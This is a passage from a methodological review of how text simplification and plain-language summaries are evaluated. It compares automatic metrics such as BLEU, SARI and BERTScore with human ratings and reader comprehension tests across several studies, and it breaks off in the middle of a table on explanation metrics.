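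High agreement among raters doesn't show that they judged the right thing. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five online workers had each rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. One language model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'. Yet the workers agreed well among themselves. Each worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other workers' ratings.

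The workers' ratings depended partly on the article, but the system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Unlike the workers, the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel was right. A metric's agreement "with humans" could depend on which panel rated the summaries, so evaluators need to know who the raters were. Ratings from the intended readers would be the natural choice for plain language, although even their ratings can differ from how well they understood the text.

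Correlation also misses constant bias, because adding 20 points to every score leaves r unchanged. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of whether simplified legal sentences keep their legal meaning, counted how often each metric gave a higher score than people did. BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with people's ratings, but it scored higher than they did in 82% of cases. Anyone who plans to accept or reject texts automatically should make this count as well, because scores that are too high let bad simplifications through, which is worse than rejecting some good ones.

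### Damaging texts on purpose

A rewrite that people rate poorly may be inaccurate, clumsy and hard to understand all at once, and the correlation between a metric and the ratings doesn't separate these problems. *APPLS* (Guo, August and colleagues, 2024) tests metrics by changing one quality of a text at a time.

One study started with 6,311 biomedical abstracts, each paired with a plain language summary by an expert. From each abstract it took the sentences that overlapped most with the expert's summary, then translated them into German and back to vary the wording. This gave a passable summary that wasn't a copy of the expert's. The study then altered this summary in 11 ways, each by increasing amounts. For example, it deleted sentences until one was left, or changed a growing share of the numbers by adding 1 to 5 to each. To make the text simpler, it replaced the sentences one by one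 with versions by GPT-4. Two people with doctorates in biology checked samples and judged that the GPT-4 versions were simpler and almost always kept the content.

The 14 measures tested were eight existing metrics, five features of the wording, such as sentence length, and ratings by GPT-4. The eight metrics included ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference; QAEval, which checks whether the text answers questions drawn from the reference; and GPT-PPL, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model.

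| Alteration | How the existing metrics responded |
|---|---|
| Simpler sentences | SARI rose. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and QAEval fell, and LENS was erratic. |
| Deleted or irrelevant sentences | BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, GPT-PPL and QAEval detected them. |
| Added definitions | BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and QAEval fell. |
| Shuffled sentences | BERTScore and LENS were the best at detecting them. |
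| Wrong names, reversed verbs, negation | BERTScore, GPT-PPL and QAEval generally detected them. |
| Changed numbers | None detected them. |

The first row is the most damaging for similarity metrics because their scores fell when a text was made simpler. The scores also fell when Guo and colleagues made simple summaries harder, so they reflected how much the text had changed, regardless of direction. BERTScore and GPT-PPL scores also changed somewhat when verbs were replaced with synonyms, which should have made no difference.

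SARI passed the simplicity test but was not sensitive to the other alterations, so its score could rise while a system deleted findings and reversed verbs. Its results also differed when GPT-3 wrote the simplifications, but not when Llama 2 or Claude did. GPT-4's ratings were sensitive to simpler wording, missing information and factual errors, but less so to shuffled sentences.

Most features of the wording changed as expected. Simpler versions had shorter sentences and more common words. They also had fewer conjunctions, although earlier research found that conjunctions help readers. Similarly, the chopped leaflet lost its "because" and "if" but got a better grade level.

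This kind of test needs no raters, and an evaluator can run it on a few dozen documents. The main choices are which kinds of damage to include and how large a drop in score counts as a response. For comparison, Guo and colleagues collected the improvements reported in summarisation and text generation papers at a major 2022 conference. The median gain was 0.55 points for BERTScore, 0.69 for BLEU and 1.71 for SARI. If reversing an instruction lowers a metric's score by less than the typical gain, the metric can't be relied on to catch that error.

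The results depend on the quality of the errors introduced into the texts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one quality may affect others and that their errors are synthetic. Their starting summaries were also made of the abstracts' own sentences, reworded by machine, and a current language model would write something quite different. Most importantly, the test shows whether a score changes but not how much the edit matters to a reader.

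### Output from language models

Most of the ratings described so far are for systems that often produced broken sentences. One of the 600 rewrites that Alva-Manchego and colleagues collected begins with a stray comma and keeps only "the stylebook is updated" from a sentence about the Associated Press. A metric may have correlated with the ratings because it detected such mistakes, and Liu and colleagues point out that current language models rarely make them.

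Wu and Arase (2024) checked metrics against people's ratings in *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*. They compared GPT-4 with Control-T5, the best of the earlier models trained for simplification. Three advanced learners of English rated 3,590 rewrites for fluency, meaning and simplicity. A rewrite counted as high quality if at least two of the three gave it the top mark on every scale. About 85% of GPT-4's rewrites passed, compared with about 31% of Control-T5's. The table shows the correlation between passing and the metric's score.

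| Metric | Control-T5 | Control-T5 without Newsela | GPT-4 | GPT-4, equal numbers of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| LENS | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

BERTScore's correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings fell to 0.36 without Control-T5's failures on Newsela, where it tended to delete most of the sentence. For example, it reduced a statement by Obama about children failing to reach their potential to a fragment about mobs with bricks and bottles. For GPT-4's rewrites, the correlation was close to zero, and testing equal numbers of good and bad rewrites raised it only to 0.20.

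The annotators also marked specific errors in 1,800 of the rewrites. They found at least one in 20% of GPT-4's rewrites and 37% of Control-T5's. GPT-4's most common error was to replace an easy word with a harder one, as when "the only female entertainer allowed to perform" became "the sole woman performer permitted". Metric scores correlated only weakly with errors of any kind, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.20 for GPT-4.

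Control-T5 had a higher system-level BLEU score than GPT-4 on both ASSET (74.5 to 59.3) and Newsela (23.5 to 13.7), but people preferred GPT-4 overall on both. SARI ranked GPT-4 higher on both datasets, as people did, but Wu and Arase had chosen GPT-4's prompts by their SARI scores, which made this agreement more likely.

The sign of the correlation can also change. Davari and colleagues included both the 600 rewrites by older systems and the LENS test set, which has rewrites by people, GPT-3.5 and other recent systems. They reversed FKGL's sign so that a higher score always means an easier text.

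| Measure | Older systems | People and newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | −0.29 |
| SARI | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| SLE | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| FKGL | −0.11 | 0.39 |

On the older rewrites, similarity to a reference was a useful sign of quality because it was a sign that the sentence made sense. Once nearly all the rewrites are fluent, the ones that depart from the reference are often the ones that simplify more. FKGL, the worst measure in the first column, is among the best in the second. The two sets also differ in their sentences, raters and number of references, so the newer systems may not be the whole cause. (SARI's 0.21 is well below the 0.359 that Alva-Manchego and colleagues found for the same 600 rewrites, which may reflect different software or settings.)

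Human references are also a problem when the systems are good, because a metric gives its highest score to the reference itself and a lower score to any rewrite that improves on it. *Redefining Simplicity* (2025) reports that people comparing GPT-4o's simplifications with the human ones often preferred GPT-4o's, from single words up to whole documents.

Liu and colleagues tried a check that needs neither references nor many raters. They had Llama 3 models of four sizes simplify 260 difficult sentences, then tested whether a metric's scores rose with model size. Human ratings of a sample of 20 sentences did rise with size, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but the scores of existing metrics did not rise consistently. The check assumes that the bigger model writes the better simplification each time, and a metric could pass by rewarding some other feature of larger models' output.

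### Where BLEU agrees with graders

BLEU works well for some tasks. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, BLEU and similar metrics had system-level correlations above 0.85 with people's judgements of whether the answers to text questions were correct. The correlations were much lower for questions about images.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected long solutions to German law exam problems. Three reviewers each graded the same 45 solutions without knowing whether a person, a person using AI or a language model had written them. BLEU, computed against an expert's reference solution, had a correlation of 0.70 with the average grade, while a metric based on sentence embeddings reached only 0.32. This is surprising because work on paraphrases suggests the opposite.

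The exam format explains much of this. German law students must name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and state the result. A good answer therefore uses the same statutes, the same definitions and many of the same phrases as the model solution. The graders' rubric also refers to that solution, so BLEU and the graders compare the answer with the same text. In simplification, readers usually judge how easy a rewrite is without having seen the reference.

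Copying the source is also less useful in an exam than in simplification, because the exam's source describes a dispute and repeating it supplies none of the legal analysis.

The spread in quality probably raised the correlation too, since the solutions came from sources ranging from people with no legal training to the strongest commercial models. With 45 solutions, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.8, and the measured correlation weakens when Nagl and colleagues control for length. They still use BLEU only as a low-compute supplement to a language model that grades with the rubric.

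## Testing what readers understand

Readers can rate two texts as equally simple and still learn more from one of them, so evaluators need to test comprehension directly. In the basic test, one group reads the source and another reads the rewrite. Both groups answer the same questions, and the evaluator compares their scores. A badly designed test can favour one version, miss a real gain in comprehension or fail to detect that the rewrite left something out.

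### Writing the questions

Readers of every version of a text should answer the same questions, because otherwise higher scores could come from easier questions rather than an easier text. The question writers should also not see the systems' output until they have finished. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, wrote their questions from the original German texts and professional simplifications before looking at their automatic system's output. Guidroz and colleagues took the same precaution.

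If a question repeats a phrase from one version of a text, readers of that version can find the answer by matching words. *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025), a study of medical texts, used questions whose wording appeared in neither the original nor the simplified text. Answer wording can cause a similar problem. In the experiment by Agrawal and Carpuat, people chose the correct answer 93% of the time when it appeared word for word in the passage, far above their usual score.

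A question also can't separate good summaries from bad ones if nearly everyone gets it right. *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries of US Supreme Court rulings and asked which area of law each case concerned. Readers got this right 96% of the time. Another question asked which way the court had ruled, and the cases included the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Many people already knew that result from the news. Trying the questions on a few people who haven't read the text is an easy way to find such problems.

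Agrawal and Carpuat took their questions from OneStopQA, which is based on *Guardian* articles that a publisher had rewritten for English learners. Answer A is correct, and the wrong answers are ranked by how badly the reader must have misunderstood. B is a plausible misreading of the relevant sentence, C reflects some attention to the text, and D has no basis in it. Agrawal and Carpuat added a fifth option, "unanswerable", for questions that can't be answered from the passage. A made-up question about the Culver sentence could be "What was the outcome of Culver's 1998 campaign?"

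| Answer | Who would probably choose it |
|---|---|
| A. Culver won the office. | Someone who understood the source or Rewrite B |
| B. Culver lost to another candidate. | Someone who misread "victorious", or who read the false version |
| C. Iowa postponed the election. | Someone who noticed only that the text is about an election in Iowa |
| D. Culver retired from politics. | Someone who didn't take in the text |
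| E. The passage doesn't say. | Someone who read Rewrite A |

Option E lets the evaluator tell a missing fact from a misunderstood one. Without it, readers of Rewrite A would have to guess, and many would guess correctly, since people write more often about winners than losers.

How to score option E depends on the purpose of the test. Agrawal and Carpuat count it as a failure, because the source does contain the answer. Säuberli and colleagues offered a similar option, but dropped 9 of their 48 questions for the automatic simplifications because the system had deleted the answers. They reasoned that a reader who correctly reports missing information shouldn't earn the system a point. Their rule measures how easy the remaining text is, while Agrawal and Carpuat's measures how much of the source reaches the reader. A system that deletes every difficult fact could do well under Säuberli and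 colleagues' rule, so Agrawal and Carpuat's is safer for a drug leaflet. A plain language summary has to omit most of its source, so the evaluator needs to decide in advance which facts belong in it and ask only about those.

Some readers choose "unanswerable" even when the text is complete. They did so for about 12% of questions on the original articles and 14% on the human simplifications. Agrawal and Carpuat found that these questions required complex inferences, which made people cautious. The baseline for judging a rewrite is therefore the original's rate, not zero.

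Another method is to take the text away and ask people to write down what they remember. This avoids hinting at the answers, but it is hard to score. When Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4's summaries with human ones, they counted how many words a person's notes shared with the summary. This has the same weakness as BLEU, because someone who reads "myocardial infarction" and writes "heart attack" loses credit despite understanding the term. Guidroz and colleagues dropped free-text answers after a pilot study because many participants wrote too little to score.

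Their pilots also showed that when people can look back at a long text, a comprehension test becomes a search exercise. They shortened the passages and ran the main experiment both with the text available during the questions and with it hidden. Hiding the text lowered scores by up to about 9 percentage points for both original and simplified versions, but the gain from simplification stayed at about 4 points.

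### Choosing readers and counting answers

Ideally, researchers would test a text on the people it is written for. In practice, they mostly recruit from paid survey sites, whose users tend to read well. Guo and colleagues excluded anyone with medical training, but 75% of their 150 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. A trial from September 2025, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, admitted only adults who rated their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher. That rule excludes many of the people who most need a plain summary.

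Prior knowledge can also distort the results. Guidroz and colleagues screened out people with a background in the subject of the texts, because pilot participants with expertise could answer from memory. But people don't always have the expertise they claim. In Guo and colleagues' study, the few people who called themselves experts on a topic scored lowest and tended to spend less time on the task.

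Nobody should read two versions of the same text, since they would remember the answers. Evaluators usually solve this by counterbalancing. Each person reads different texts in different versions, and the evaluator rotates the assignments so that every version gets the same number of readers.

Paid participants often rush. Guo and colleagues collected 1,750 responses, 1,346 of them complete. For a stricter analysis, they removed everyone who failed an attention check or whose completion time fell outside the middle half of all times, which left 459. The time rule alone removes about half of the responses, however carefully people read, so it probably discarded some slow, conscientious readers.

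The number of answers needed depends mostly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers for two versions, a standard formula for the number of answers per version is

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Correct answers with each version | Difference in points | Answers needed per version |
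|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 10 | 290 |
| 75% and 80% | 5 | 1,090 |
| 44.3% and 48.2% | 3.9 | 2,560 |
| 80.0% and 82.4% | 2.4 | 4,150 |

The last two rows use results from real experiments described below. The formula assumes that answers are independent. Answers from the same person or about the same text are not, so a real study usually needs more answers. Extra readers can't make up for a lack of texts. If a thousand people answer ten questions, the evaluator learns a lot about those ten questions but little about other texts.

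### Nine systems and 180 questions

Agrawal and Carpuat used 60 paragraphs with three questions each. They tested the original, the publisher's simplification and the output of nine automatic systems. Their 112 participants, all native English speakers, read six paragraphs each. One person answered each question for each version, so every version received 180 answers.

| Version | Correct answers | SARI | BERTScore |
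|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | – | – |
| Human simplification | 77.2% | – | – |
| MUSS, supervised | 76.1% | 45.1 | 0.940 |
| ControlT5-Wiki | 74.4% | 44.8 | 0.938 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 41.4 | 0.927 |
| MUSS, unsupervised | 73.3% | 40.7 | 0.937 |
| ControlSup, grade 7 | 70.6% | 29.3 | 0.946 |
| EditCL, grade 7 | 69.4% | 30.5 | 0.939 |
| EditCL, grade 5 | 69.4% | 39.7 | 0.929 |
| ControlSup, grade 5 | 67.8% | 38.4 | 0.939 |
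| Keep It Simple | 20.5% | 33.1 | 0.893 |

The best system scored within about two points of the original. Keep It Simple cut the paragraphs from an average of 137 words to 74, and its readers marked 64% of the questions as unanswerable. The system with the highest BERTScore, 0.946, ranked fifth of nine in the reader test, while ChatGPT tied for second despite having the second-lowest BERTScore.

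People who read EditCL's output chose the plausible misreading for 10% to 11% of questions, compared with 6% for people who read the original. Agrawal and Carpuat suspect that EditCL's sentences, which the system builds by inserting and deleting words, were less fluent and so easier to misread.

They then ranked the systems by each metric and compared the rankings with the readers' results, using Spearman's ρ.

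| Metric | All nine systems | Without Keep It Simple |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.19 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore F1, against the human simplification | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| SARI | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SARI, add part only | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| SARI, keep part only | −0.13 | −0.62 |

BERTScore's modest agreement with the readers disappears when one very poor system is excluded. SARI's agreement remains, and Agrawal and Carpuat conclude that it is better than BLEU or BERTScore for ranking systems by how well they preserve meaning. This is surprising because raters in earlier studies often judged that texts with high SARI scores had lost meaning.

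Much of the correlation seems to come from a single difference between strong and weak models. The four systems with the highest SARI also had the four highest reader scores, and all four were built on large pretrained language models. ControlSup and EditCL were trained from scratch. Within the weaker group, the output that readers understood best had the lowest SARI score. SARI also ranked Keep It Simple above two systems whose readers answered more than three times as many questions correctly. BERTScore correctly ranked Keep It Simple last.

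Nine systems are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could lie between about 0.12 and 0.94 for SARI, and between about −0.45 and 0.81 for BERTScore F1. Agrawal and Carpuat also tested 16 scores. With nine systems, the best of 16 scores unrelated to comprehension would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 by chance.

The reader scores are uncertain too. Apart from Keep It Simple, the systems ranged from 122 to 137 correct answers out of 180, a spread of about 8 percentage points. With samples of this size, two versions need to differ by about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Using the same questions for every version removes some of the noise, but the exact order of these eight systems is still doubtful.

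Agrawal and Carpuat checked whether their ranking was stable by drawing random subsets of the 60 passages and averaging the results over 50 draws. The ranking became stable once the subsets contained more than 40 passages. But subsets that large inevitably resemble the full set, so this doesn't show that new readers or new passages would produce the same ranking.

### Readers who already read well

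Agrawal and Carpuat's participants answered 139 questions correctly with the human simplification and 141 with the original. The researchers expected no improvement because the participants were native speakers. Their test measures whether a rewrite keeps the information, but it can't show whether the rewrite makes the information easier to understand, because a rewrite can score at most about as well as the original.

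A larger experiment with texts from the same collection did find a small gain. In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension* (2025), Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 180 adult native speakers, most of them students. Each person read 27 paragraphs in the original version and 27 in the simplified version, which gave 4,860 answers per version. Accuracy rose from 80.0% with the original paragraphs to 82.4% with the simplified ones. Agrawal and Carpuat's sample was far too small to detect a gain of this size.

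Only 4 of the 180 readers improved significantly when tested individually. Others may have improved too, but with 27 answers per version, a reader would have to gain about 21 points for the improvement to be statistically significant. Four is also roughly the number of false positives a 5% significance test would produce if nobody had improved. Gruteke Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their comprehension estimates are less reliable than their eye-movement measurements.

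They also report that people who did worst on the original texts gained most from simplification, with a correlation of 0.66. This is poor evidence for simplifying texts mainly for weaker readers, although they may well benefit most. The gain is the simplified score minus the original score, so anyone who did badly on the originals by chance will seem to gain more. If all readers were equally able and their scores differed only by luck, the correlation would be about 0.71.

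Simplification had a clearer effect on reading speed. About 42% of participants spent significantly less time looking at each word. Slower readers sped up the most, but they did not improve more than others on the questions. Reading times can therefore help an evaluator measure effort, but faster reading doesn't necessarily mean better understanding.

*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) checks readability scores against eye-tracking measurements of reading ease. For each text, it calculates how much reading ease differs between the original and the simplified version, and correlates this with the difference in readability score. Using differences removes most of the influence of topic, so a metric can't do well just because it rates physics articles as harder than football articles. The same method would work with comprehension scores,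 though each text would need many readers. The eye-tracking analysis used an average of 106 readers per version.

### GPT-4 against human summaries

Guo and colleagues started with 50 biomedical abstracts that had human-written plain language summaries. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. Four prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none. Participants could see the summary while they answered three multiple-choice questions about the purpose, methods and main results of the study it described. Llama 3 wrote the questions, because questions from GPT-4 might have favoured its own summaries, and people reviewed them.

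No GPT-4 version got significantly higher ratings than the human summaries on any quality, and the version GPT-4 was told to write simply got the lowest ratings for simplicity. On three readability formulas, including FKGL, all of GPT-4's summaries scored as easier than the human ones. But people answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries, though the recall task showed no significant difference. An evaluator would have picked GPT-4 by the formulas and the human writers by the questions, and called it a tie by the ratings.

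Guo and colleagues don't know why the human summaries worked better. One possible reason is that they were the shortest, which makes an answer easier to find. They would also have had an advantage if Llama 3 wrote the questions from them rather than from the abstracts, but the methods section doesn't specify which it used.

They then tested whether ten automatic metrics predicted the comprehension scores, using the stricter set of 459 responses. For each metric they fitted a model of the form

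test score = a + b · (metric score) + (reader) + (abstract) + error

The reader and abstract terms are there because some people do better on every summary and some topics are harder. The metric scores are standardised, so b is the change in the test score when the metric rises by one standard deviation.

| Metric | Coefficient b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| QAEval | 0.039 | 0.013 to 0.065 |
| Coherence, topic of the passage | 0.033 | 0.006 to 0.059 |
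| Coherence, order of the sentences | 0.032 | 0.006 to 0.058 |
| GPT-PPL | 0.014 | −0.012 to 0.041 |
| BERTScore | 0.011 | −0.015 to 0.037 |
| BLEU | 0.007 | −0.019 to 0.034 |
| LENS | 0.006 | −0.020 to 0.033 |
| ROUGE | −0.001 | −0.027 to 0.025 |
| METEOR | −0.010 | −0.036 to 0.016 |
| SARI | −0.016 | −0.042 to 0.010 |

Only QAEval, the question-answering metric, was significant after a correction for testing ten metrics. The two coherence scores, which use a language model to estimate how well each sentence fits the rest, narrowly missed significance. Even QAEval's effect is small, at 0.039 on a test scored from 0 to 1, or about one extra correct answer for every eight or nine summaries read. Its interval overlaps widely with BERTScore's, so the data don't establish that QAEval is better.

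People's own ratings did predict comprehension, with coefficients from 0.037 for simplicity to 0.048 for faithfulness, even though the ratings missed the advantage of the human summaries. This is probably because a person who follows a particular summary tends to rate it well and answer correctly, while the average ratings of the different versions were nearly the same. Ratings can therefore partly reflect how well one reader understood one text and still be a poor way to choose between two writers.

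### Why the two studies disagree about SARI

SARI was the best metric in Agrawal and Carpuat's experiment and the worst in Guo and colleagues'. Both results can be correct. Agrawal and Carpuat compared system averages, where errors on single paragraphs cancel out, while Guo and colleagues predicted how one person would do on three questions about one summary, which is a much noisier target.

The texts in the GPT-4 study also differed less from one another. Agrawal and Carpuat tested systems ranging from models trained from scratch to ChatGPT, and SARI largely separated the strong models from the weak ones. Guo and colleagues compared only GPT-4 and human writers, with no weak system. The same restriction of range also weakened the metrics on better rewrites in the rating studies.

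However, lack of data can't fully explain the second result, because the interval for SARI rules out any gain of more than about one percentage point per standard deviation. SARI may help a developer spot a large difference between generations of systems, but there is no sign that it can help someone choose between two fluent summaries of the same paper. BERTScore does no better, since it correctly identified the one disastrous system but was otherwise close to useless in both experiments.

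### Google's trial and its successors

Guidroz and colleagues at Google ran the largest of these experiments. Their 4,563 participants read passages from 31 texts on medicine, biology, law, finance, literature and technology. Some read the original, some a version that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had simplified, and some both. Each text had two questions with five possible answers each.

When readers could see the text while answering questions, their accuracy was 44.3% with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The largest gain was in medicine, where accuracy on passages from research articles rose by 14.6 points. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in technology and 3.5 in law.

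The biggest improvement on any question was 38 points, for a passage about a lung disease. The simplified version replaced "gas exchange is impaired" with a statement that the lungs "cannot exchange gases properly". Scores tended to improve most on questions that people found hard with the original text. People did worse on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to chance or to the model distorting the text.

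Perceived ease rose by 0.33 and confidence by 0.24 on five-point scales. People felt more confident about most subjects, including some where their accuracy hardly changed. A developer who relied on confidence would have overestimated the benefit, and Guidroz and colleagues recommend measuring both confidence and accuracy.

Participants in the trial got fewer than half of the answers right with the text in front of them, so many were probably not trying very hard. Guidroz and colleagues expect that this lowered scores in every group, and they can't say how much a motivated patient would gain. The result for medicine is also based on only five texts and ten questions. Its interval is narrow because there were many readers, but it doesn't account for the chance that five other articles would have given a different result.

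Google's result is consistent with the finding that GPT-4's summaries were harder to understand than human ones. Guidroz and colleagues compared machine rewrites with their sources, while Guo and colleagues compared machine summaries with human ones. A machine rewrite can be easier to understand than a research abstract but harder than a good plain language summary. Google's developers also used a program to revise their prompt 824 times so that rewrites would lose as little information as possible, while GPT-4 got one short prompt.

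How well the human version is written matters just as much. Ash and colleagues had 120 people read either GPT-4's summaries of Supreme Court cases, written at a seventh-grade level, or summaries by legal professionals. About 80% of those who read GPT-4's summaries correctly identified which way the court had ruled, compared with 74% across both groups. Guessing would give 50%, since there were only two possible answers. The professional summaries scored 30 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a level suited to university graduates, while GPT-4's scored 65, so the experts were apparently not writing for the general public.

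Many comparisons still don't test comprehension. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, had 13 assessors rate 36 summaries without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT-4o's summaries had a median readability score of 10 out of 10, compared with 8 for the human ones, and assessors judged 64% of them fit to submit, compared with 36% of the human ones. A publisher might replace its human writers on this evidence. A newer model and weaker human summaries may fully explain why these results differ from Guo and colleagues', but only a comprehension test could confirm that readers understood more.

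Much of the medical literature has the same gap. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, covers 38 studies in which 508 people assessed 12,922 simplified reports. Its main outcomes are ratings and readability scores.

### Second-language readers and readers with disabilities

Students and survey workers are easy to recruit, but results from them may not apply to the people for whom simplified text is written. The evidence on second-language readers is mixed. Rets and Rogaten gave 37 adults who had learned English as a second language either original or simplified texts, and those who read the simplified texts understood them better. *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners* (Murphy Odo, 2025) compared an original passage with a human simplification and an AI one. Neither simplification was easier to understand than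 the original after adjusting for readers' familiarity with the topic. Differences in the texts and the readers' level may explain part of the disagreement, and researchers who don't measure prior knowledge can't rule it out as the cause of their results.

A natural way to test whether simpler text helps people with low health literacy is to give everyone the same information at different levels of difficulty and compare the gaps in understanding between groups. *The Readability Study* (2024) did this in a randomised trial of health information at several grade levels, because guidelines recommend specific grades even though it was unclear whether lowering the grade improves what patients know.

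Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 young adults with intellectual disabilities in Austria and 18 people without, mostly current or former students. Both groups read 12 German texts. Each person saw some texts in the original, some in a professional simplification and some in a version by an automatic system built on mBART, a language model from 2020. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which is common in educational testing:

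P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ + α − β − δ))

Here μ is the general level, α is the reader's ability, β is the difficulty of the question and δ is the difficulty of the text version. Estimating these together keeps a version from looking bad just because it was paired with weaker readers or harder questions.

The model also helps explain why an evaluator learns little from an easy test. If a better text lowers δ by 1, a reader's 50% chance of answering correctly rises to 73%, but a 95% chance rises only to 98%. The students answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, and every student got the same 25 of the 48 questions right, so those 25 could not distinguish between versions. The participants with disabilities answered 47.5% correctly, where guessing would give about 25%.

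Even so, the students did measurably better with the professional simplifications than with the originals. For the participants with disabilities, the professional versions were also the easiest and the originals the hardest, but the differences were smaller. Säuberli and colleagues review an earlier study of readers with Down syndrome, which found no significant differences in comprehension, although participants liked the simplified texts.

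Ratings worked worst for participants with disabilities, the people who needed simplification most. They rated the automatic versions slightly easier than the originals, but their ratings barely distinguished the professional versions from the originals. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that people who lose interest in a text may rate it more or less at random, whereas on a multiple-choice test they will score close to chance, which the evaluator can recognise.

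Reading speed was unreliable for a similar reason. Some participants with disabilities appeared to read thousands of words per minute, which means they skipped the text and went straight to the questions, where it was shown again. They skipped the original texts more often than the simplified ones, so an evaluator who took speed as a sign of ease would have concluded that the originals were easier.

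The two groups' results also differed for the automatic system. The students found its output at least as hard as the originals on every measure, while the participants with disabilities did slightly better on the questions when they read its output. Säuberli and colleagues suspect that students are more sensitive to grammatical mistakes. If so, a developer who tests only on students could reject a system that helps its intended readers.

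## Judging a rewrite that adds explanation

A rewrite can restate every fact in its source in plain words and still confuse readers, because the original writer assumed knowledge they don't have. Rewrite B, "Culver won the 1998 election for Iowa Secretary of State", keeps the whole meaning, but a reader who knows only the federal office may still take Culver for a diplomat. Comparing the rewrite with the source is enough to check whether the meaning was kept, but whether the rewrite explains enough depends on what the reader already knows. The words that would help may appear in neither the source nor any reference.

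Rewrite C adds such an explanation: "Culver won the 1998 election for Iowa Secretary of State, the official who oversees the state's elections." BLEU and BERTScore both rank this version last, although a newcomer to American politics would probably learn the most from it.

### What the added words cost

Rewrite C is Rewrite B plus nine tokens, counting the comma and the possessive "'s" separately. BLEU counts only those two as matches, the "'s" because Reference 1 contains "Iowa's". The added clause also uses "the" twice, but neither use counts, because no reference contains the word more than once and Rewrite B already matched it. Single-word precision therefore falls from 11/11 to 13/20. The clause adds no matches longer than one token, and it separates "State" from the full stop, which breaks one matching run at each longer length.

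| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite B | 11/11 | 6/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.91 | 51 |
| Rewrite C (adds an explanation) | 13/20 | 5/19 | 3/18 | 2/17 | 1 | 24 |

Rewrite C is longer than every reference, so it incurs no brevity penalty, but its score still falls by more than half. The loss grows with the amount of explanation. If a rewrite doubles its length with words that no reference contains, all four n-gram precisions are at most one half, so BLEU cannot exceed 50 even if the rest matches a reference exactly.

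BERTScore's precision falls for the same reason, though by less, because an unmatched token still gets partial credit. Under the simplified scoring used earlier, a token scores 1 if it occurs in the other text and 0.6 if it doesn't. Six of Rewrite C's 20 tokens don't occur in Reference 3, so

P = (14 × 1 + 6 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.88

Rewrite B's precision was 1. Recall rises slightly, from 0.900 for Rewrite B to 0.925 for Rewrite C, but only because Rewrite C has a comma, as Reference 3 does. F1 drops from 0.947 to 0.902, which is below the unchanged source (0.940) and well below the version in which Culver lost the election (0.975). Rewrite C would still come last if 0.6 were replaced by any other value below 1.

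SARI's add score rewards a new word only if a reference writer also used it. Four of Rewrite C's nine new words match a reference, one of them "'s" by accident, and the add score falls from 0.55 to 0.47.

Suppose the clause had said "the official who manages the state's diplomacy". This is false and would confirm the mistake that the explanation should prevent. It has the same number of tokens and the same matches, so BLEU is again 24 and the simplified BERTScore is again 0.902. Real embeddings would probably score the true version slightly higher, since "elections" resembles the reference's "election". But for the same reason, they would probably also favour "the official who cancels the state's elections", which is false too.

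Rewrite C's score might barely rise even if an evaluator asked the reference writers to add explanations too, because a writer might explain who Culver was instead, or call the official "the person in charge of voting in Iowa".

### Metrics and ratings of explanations

Researchers have compared these metrics with people's ratings of other free-text explanations, mostly the reasons a system gives for its own answers. *e-ViL* (2021) tested systems that answer questions about pictures and then justify their answers. Three people rated how well each of 3,566 explanations justified its answer. One explanation, "because it's cloudy", did not adequately support the answer that the sea was not calm.

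| Metric | All three datasets | Easiest dataset (VQA-X) | Hardest dataset (VCR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.138 |
| BLEU | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.038 |

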